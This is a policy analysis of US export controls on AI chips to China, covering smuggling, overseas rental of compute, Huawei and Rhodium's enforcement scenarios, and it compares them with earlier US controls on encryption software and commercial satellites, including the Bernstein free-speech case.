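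Nvidia long denied that its chips were being smuggled into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, first publicly admitted it at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He told senators he believed people were smuggling in computers containing Nvidia chips. He blamed companies far down the supply chain, "our customers' customers' customer", and insisted that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips or broken export law (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). His admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since he had good reason to keep denying it, but it gives little indication of how many chips are involved.

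Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities have been investigating since 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after the company blocked some inspections of its chips. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At the price per chip of Aolani's cluster, that would buy about 66,000 B200s, or up to 165,000 H100-equivalents. Even if all of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China, which nobody has shown, they would be at most a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

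On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence for American goods and will probably not get one. One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The Malaysian company pledged its entire business as security for the loan, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba is contesting the listing and says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. But the loan shows that a Chinese company can have a large financial interest in chips that another company formally owns.

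The public evidence on rented compute consists mainly of individual deals. ByteDance's planned cluster, another 7,000 chips it was considering in Indonesia, all of Datasection's Blackwells and INF Tech's chips come to about 60,000 chips. That is 120,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents, or about a tenth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The true total could be higher, because companies have little reason to publicise such contracts, or lower, because some of these chips may never have been installed.

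### China's own chips

The Chinese government would rather its companies used Chinese chips. In January 2026 BIS began allowing licensed sales to China of some stronger Nvidia chips, including the H200. It limited each product's shipments to China and Macau to half of its US sales, and required buyers to screen anyone using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). By November Nvidia had stopped selling H200s in China and was telling investors to expect no revenue from the country. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes Beijing as forgoing American chips to become self-reliant.

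Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman. He argues that American restrictions created this demand and that more restrictions would help Huawei further.

He may be right about the demand, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips still provide only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia's do. With so little computing power available in China, a Chinese lab that wants to train a large model has good reason to use chips in other countries. This may even suit the Chinese government for now, since labs can keep training abroad while Huawei keeps its customers in China.

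### Bargaining or enforcement

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) sets out two policies Washington could follow. Washington could let Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest US cloud companies, then use their dependence as leverage in bargaining. Or it could enforce its controls strictly by stopping smuggling and remote access and withdrawing the H200 licences.

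Whether to tighten controls depends heavily on what happens when AI systems start to build their own successors. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think this could give the leader a decisive advantage within months, and that the United States should therefore use its lead in compute while it has one. They add that American labs can slow down for safety only if Chinese labs do too. Jensen Huang and others expect AI to improve more gradually, and would rather keep China dependent on American chips than push it to make its own.

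Rhodium estimates how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use, including what they rent:

| China's chip production | US bargains | US enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Enforcement produces a larger American lead in both rows, but the difference is much larger if China's chipmakers struggle. Enforcement also works sooner. In 2027, total American compute would be 12 times the Chinese total with enforcement and 7 times with bargaining. If the American total were the same in both cases, Chinese companies would have about 40% less compute under enforcement.

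Bargaining is somewhat better than these ratios suggest. Under that policy, Chinese companies would get some of their compute from data centres run by American companies, which the US government could order to stop serving them. It can't do that to data centres in China that use Huawei chips. But the threat only helps if a president is willing to carry it out, and by then American cloud companies would be earning money from these customers and lobbying to keep them.

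Rhodium thinks that Washington must stop smuggling and unregulated chip rental under either policy. That seems right, because a Chinese lab won't accept American conditions if it can get the same chips without them. BIS could use the November rule for either policy, by refusing nearly all licences or by granting them only to American cloud companies. Rhodium expects a muddled mix of the two, partly because the administration worries about Chinese retaliation.

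Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) doubts that control over chips gives Washington much lasting leverage. It argues that demand for AI makes smuggling too profitable to stop, that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms instead of more hardware, and that countries also compete on how widely they use AI. Its main example is DeepSeek, which built strong models cheaply despite the controls.

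The argument about smuggling is well supported, but the argument about algorithms is weaker, because a lab with more chips can use better algorithms too. ByteDance probably would not have planned a $2.5 billion cluster in Malaysia if better algorithms could replace it. Serving many users also takes a lot of chips, because each answer has to be computed.

Chatham House recommends adding further controls, such as checking who uses powerful systems through the cloud and limiting what and how much those users can ask. The November rule adds some of these checks, but the US government wrote it alone, and Chatham House warns that national rules leave gaps between countries. The rule relies on data-centre operators in Malaysia and Japan to ask their customers questions that their own governments may not require.

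### Control over the chips and control over the lab

When ByteDance or Tencent trains a model in Malaysia or Japan, the company remains under Chinese authority. Beijing can summon its executives and block its sale. Under China's new travel limits, engineers might need official approval for a trip like the one with the suitcases. An American lab that kept its headquarters in San Francisco and trained in Abu Dhabi would be in a similar position, except that the US government could also cut off its chips.

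When a Chinese lab trains a model in a foreign data centre, the US government can deny the data centre new chips and perhaps force it to drop the lab as a customer. But it can't take back a finished model once the weights reach China.

If BIS refuses the licences in February, Chinese labs will have to rely more on smuggled chips and on Huawei, and Washington will find it harder to see what they are training. Supporters of bargaining are right to count these as drawbacks. But Huawei can't yet replace the chips the labs would lose, so strict enforcement would probably slow their training in 2027. If Huawei expands as quickly as Rhodium's optimistic scenario assumes, more than half of the lead the United States gained in 2027 would be gone by 2030.

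## Earlier US controls on encryption and commercial satellites

The United States has twice put strict export limits on a commercial technology in which American companies led the world, and both times it later relaxed them. In the 1990s it limited the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad, a precedent often cited in arguments about AI. From 1999 to 2014 it regulated commercial satellites as weapons. Most American companies stayed in the country under both sets of rules, but some of their work and sales went abroad.

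### Forty-bit keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the US government originally treated nearly all encryption as a munition, which companies could export only with the State Department's permission. The department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys, and sometimes let banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies have 56-bit keys.

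A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At the same speed, the machine would have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds.

The government wanted to be able to break the encryption foreigners used. Officials argued that stronger products would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages from American intelligence. But Americans could use any encryption at home, so companies such as Netscape and Microsoft sold strong versions of their web software in the United States and weaker, 40-bit versions abroad. Software companies complained that developing separate products for the two markets was impractical. In a 1996 study, the Commerce Department and the National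 Security Agency (NSA) acknowledged that the controls might have discouraged companies from improving the security of their general-purpose software.

Some of the weak versions remained in use long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites, including the NSA's, still accepted export-strength keys, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

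### Sun's Russian partner and RSA's Australian subsidiary

The controls covered American technology and technical help from Americans, so a company could try to avoid them by selling foreign-built products. CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997) reported that Sun Microsystems, a Californian computer maker, planned to sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company founded by former Soviet rocket scientists. The software used keys of 128 bits or more. Sun owned 10% of Elvis+ and intended to ship the software from distributors outside the United States.

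The Commerce Department began investigating whether Sun had given the Russians technical help, which would have brought the software under US rules. According to EKR's *Sun to hold Elvis+ export* (1998), a mailing-list copy of a Wall Street Journal report, the review had lasted nine months and the software was still not on sale. The department had delayed the product without ruling it illegal. Sun's lawyers had advised that the company didn't need permission, but the US government was a major customer, and a Sun vice president said the company felt obliged to be a "good citizen".

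The work continued without Sun. The executive behind the plan resigned to start an internet security company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+, and they intended to hire much of the Russian team.

RSA Data Security, an American company whose encryption methods many others licensed, negotiated with the Commerce Department for months before opening a subsidiary in Brisbane in January 1999. According to American Banker's *Australia deal sets stage for RSA encryption parley*, the subsidiary could sell encryption with keys of any length without special licences, provided that its products contained no American technology and RSA's American employees did not work on them.

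RSA managed this by hiring two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson. They had already written a free version of SSL, the protocol that secured web traffic, and RSA based its new product on their work. Tech Monitor reported that RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, saw moving production offshore as the only way to compete in world markets with rivals such as Baltimore Technologies, a company with Irish and British roots. *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*, a notice from WilmerHale, the law firm that advised RSA, confirms that RSA set up the subsidiary in cooperation with the department. So the US government knowingly let a company that kept its headquarters in California profit from strong encryption abroad, as long as foreigners did the work.

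### Counting foreign products

By the end of the 1990s, foreign encryption was easy to find. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used strong methods such as Triple DES, which applies an older 56-bit method three times. Britain had the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The researchers judged that foreign products were, on average, about as good as American ones.

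An earlier survey had found 656 foreign products in December 1997, so the total had grown by 22% in about a year and a half. Part of this growth probably came from better searching. For instance, five of Mexico's six products were commercial ones the researchers had newly discovered. The count also doesn't measure how many copies each product sold. The 1997 survey listed 963 American products, more than all the foreign ones combined, and the 1996 government study found that American companies still dominated the world software market.

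Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. These interests are a reason to be careful with the survey's judgement of product quality, but they matter less for its count, because the researchers published a list of the products.

Hoffman and colleagues also report that American companies including Sun, RSA and PGP had bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so that they could ship from countries with looser rules. The researchers did not think the United States was losing the technology, because people in many other countries already had the skills. When the US government asked for designs for a new encryption standard, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad. In October 2000 the government chose a design by two Belgians.

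The clearest commercial loss in a 1998 report by a presidential advisory group involves Brokat, a German company. According to the report, Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software and was also selling in the United States. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue, so American companies had lost sales of banking software because of a restriction on one small part of it. But Brokat is a single, very successful example, and the group said export controls were a serious factor in the computer security market, though not the only one.

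Foreign companies used the restrictions to advertise their own products. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised full-strength encryption with no back doors, and the British company JCP called American export versions "crippled". An Indian intelligence agency said it might require the country's banks to buy Indian security software. In 2026, rivals of the American AI labs advertised in much the same way after the June order.

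### How the limits ended

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a report on encryption policy. Its committee, chaired by a former deputy secretary of state, concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable and would do more good than harm. It recommended allowing exports of 56-bit encryption and gradually relaxing the other controls, but not abolishing them.

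The Clinton administration first tried a compromise. In late 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery" within two years. Key recovery gives a third party a way to unlock encrypted data, so that police with legal authority can read it. Foreign customers distrusted it, and some governments and security companies told them that all American encryption had a back door. The administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1998.

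In September 1999 the US government announced that it would drop limits on key length for most customers, and new rules followed on January 14, 2000. After a technical review, a company could sell retail products with keys of any length to anyone outside seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. Foreigners in the United States no longer needed a licence to work on encryption for American companies. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies still had to submit products for review and report some sales afterwards, and the government could still examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

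It is hard to say how much foreign competition contributed to the change, because other pressures also favored relaxing the controls. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and a bill to relax the controls had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority. The government was also losing a lawsuit in California.

### What happened to the Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the State Department is the usual source for the claim that American law treats computer code as speech. Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" his academic paper, the program's source code or his instructions in English. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected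 by the First Amendment.

On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the district judge by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas. Anyone who wanted to publish encryption source code online or on a disk therefore needed the government's permission to speak. Officials could refuse whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The majority held that a licensing system with so much discretion and so few safeguards was unconstitutional.

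Samson writes in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice, et al* that Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but suggested that the Supreme Court might want to review the ruling. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought people mostly use encryption code to keep messages secret, not to express anything.

The ruling never took effect. The day after the ruling, the Department of Justice (1999) announced that the export rules remained in full force while it considered an appeal. On September 30 the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government issued its new export rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel.

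The judge dismissed Bernstein's lawsuit in 2003, but accounts differ on when and why. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* says she ruled in July that Bernstein lacked standing to sue. McCullagh (2003) reported that she dismissed the case in October, after the Bush administration said it would no longer enforce parts of the rules. No appeals court decided whether the revised rules were constitutional.

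A withdrawn opinion doesn't bind any court, even in California. Lawyers can still quote its reasoning, but they have a better precedent in *Junger v. Daley*, which a different appeals court decided in April 2000 and did not withdraw. That court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. A court in Washington had ruled for the government in 1996, after the State Department let Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code. The judge declined to second-guess the president on foreign policy.

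### Does free speech protect a model?

The argument from these cases applies more strongly to an AI lab's training code than to its model weights. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages and discuss them with one another. Mark and Scher expect courts not to protect weights, which they compare to compiled object code.

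They also write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, but the judges left that question open because the Snuffle case didn't involve any. Comparing model weights to object code is still reasonable, because the panel protected source code on the grounds that people read it, and nobody reads weights that way.

A lab could reply that researchers do study weights, and that publishing them lets others test the lab's claims. This argument may be persuasive for an open-weight release, but the export rules already exempt published software. The argument would be little help to a lab copying secret weights to its own data centre in Toronto, because the lab would not be communicating with anyone. Free speech is therefore a weak defence for a lab that wants to leave the country with its model.

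Access to a running model raises a different issue because users receive text, not code. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to produce. An American customer who used Fable in June could therefore have argued that the order took away a means of expression. The government could have replied that it was restricting a hacking tool and that customers could still write whatever they liked with other models. Mark and Scher expect courts to let the government require developers to get approval before releasing a model or offering access to it, provided that Congress creates the requirement by law.

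The 1999 panel's objections to the licensing procedure would also apply to the June order, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick set no deadline for deciding on a licence and no criteria for reimposing the controls. The panel also rejected the idea that a speaker has no complaint if the government cuts off only a foreign audience. But a court would consider these points only after deciding that the order restricted speech. It would probably never reach them if it saw the order as a limit on a machine's function.

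### Satellites as weapons

Controls on commercial satellites went in the opposite direction from those on encryption. By 1996 the government had moved satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls, and American companies were launching some of them on cheap Chinese rockets. In February of that year, a Chinese rocket crashed with a satellite built by Loral. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American manufacturer, helped review the failure. A congressional committee later concluded that the companies had given China knowledge that could improve its missiles.

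Congress responded by putting all commercial satellites back on the munitions list from March 15, 1999. Manufacturers needed the State Department's permission to export a satellite or a part for one, and often to discuss technical details with a foreign customer. The rules also applied to foreign satellites that contained American parts. A French company that used a single controlled American component needed the US government's permission to sell the finished satellite to someone else, and could not launch it from China.

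European manufacturers therefore had a reason to do without American parts. The company now called Thales Alenia Space developed a satellite that it advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning it had no components covered by the US munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. It sold several to Asian operators, which launched them on Chinese rockets. One of these satellites, Chinasat 6B, was launched in 2007.

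Even a large European company, Thales Alenia Space, failed to keep controlled American parts out of its supposedly ITAR-free satellites. In 2013 the American electronics supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over exports that broke the munitions rules. It had wrongly classified some of its parts as uncontrolled, and parts like these had ended up in the satellites. Thales Alenia Space stopped offering the product, though the satellites it had built were already in orbit.

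### The fall in market share

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, calculated that the US share of world satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. An analysis in The Space Review found that the US share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell less, from an average of 83% before the 1999 change to 50% afterwards. The two figures measure different things, and the association's starts four years before the change, so some of the fall it shows may have come earlier.

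American satellite makers lost market share, but they had problems besides export controls at the time. Several satellite phone companies went bankrupt around 2000, and the collapse of the telecoms boom reduced orders for all manufacturers. European manufacturers had merged into larger groups with government support. A strong dollar also made American satellites expensive.

In 2007 the Commerce Department and the Air Force published a survey in which American space companies blamed export rules for nearly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales. That was a small part of their total revenue, most of which came from the US government. The true loss could have been larger, since companies can't count customers who never asked for a price, or smaller, since export rules are a convenient explanation for losing a contract. The rule probably caused a substantial part of the fall, but the market-share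 figures can't show how much.

The controls probably hurt small suppliers most. A 2008 CSIS study found that the largest manufacturers were doing reasonably well but that component makers were struggling with compliance costs. A big contractor could employ export lawyers and rely on military orders, while a small company might stop selling abroad.

A law signed in January 2013 let the president relax the rule. In November 2014, control of most commercial satellites and their parts returned to the Commerce Department, although some of the more sensitive ones stayed on the munitions list. Exports to allies became easier, and a foreign satellite with a small share of American parts no longer needed US permission for sale to most countries. The ban on Chinese launches remained. American manufacturers have since recovered strongly in the number of satellites they build, but the 2014 change explains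 little of this, because the increase comes mostly from the thousands that SpaceX builds for its own Starlink internet service.

One American manufacturer did come under foreign ownership in 2012, when the Canadian company MDA bought Loral's satellite business but kept the factory in California. The parent company later moved its legal home from Canada to the United States and renamed itself Maxar, partly to win more work from the US government. Being American was worth more to the company than escaping US export rules, which would have applied to the California factory whoever owned it.

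### Software, satellites and chips

Building a capable encryption product took a few skilled programmers and ordinary computers. The methods were public, so RSA, an American company, could build one from scratch in Brisbane with two people who already knew how. The government could bar American companies from contributing their own code and engineers to such a project, but it couldn't stop the project itself.

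Like RSA, an AI lab could hire excellent researchers in Brisbane, but that wouldn't be enough for frontier training, because the US government can block most of the supply of chips. It might be enough for a smaller model or one built on open weights. Once a lab has published a model's weights, controlling the model is much like controlling encryption software in 1999, although running the largest models takes far more hardware.

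Satellites resemble AI training more closely than encryption does, because both require expensive facilities and specialised parts. The United States controlled some of the parts for satellites, but European companies could already build most of a satellite, and customers could buy from them. Chinese labs now offer foreign customers a similar alternative to American models. But these labs depend much more on American chips than European satellite makers did on American components, which gives the US government more power over them.

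Most American companies stayed, but this is weaker evidence about AI labs than it looks, because the encryption and satellite rules restricted exports and not domestic sales. A company that wanted more foreign sales could open a subsidiary, as RSA did, and had little to gain from moving its headquarters. A strict limit on training would affect everything a lab does, including the products it sells to Americans, so the lab would have a much stronger reason to leave than Sun or RSA had.
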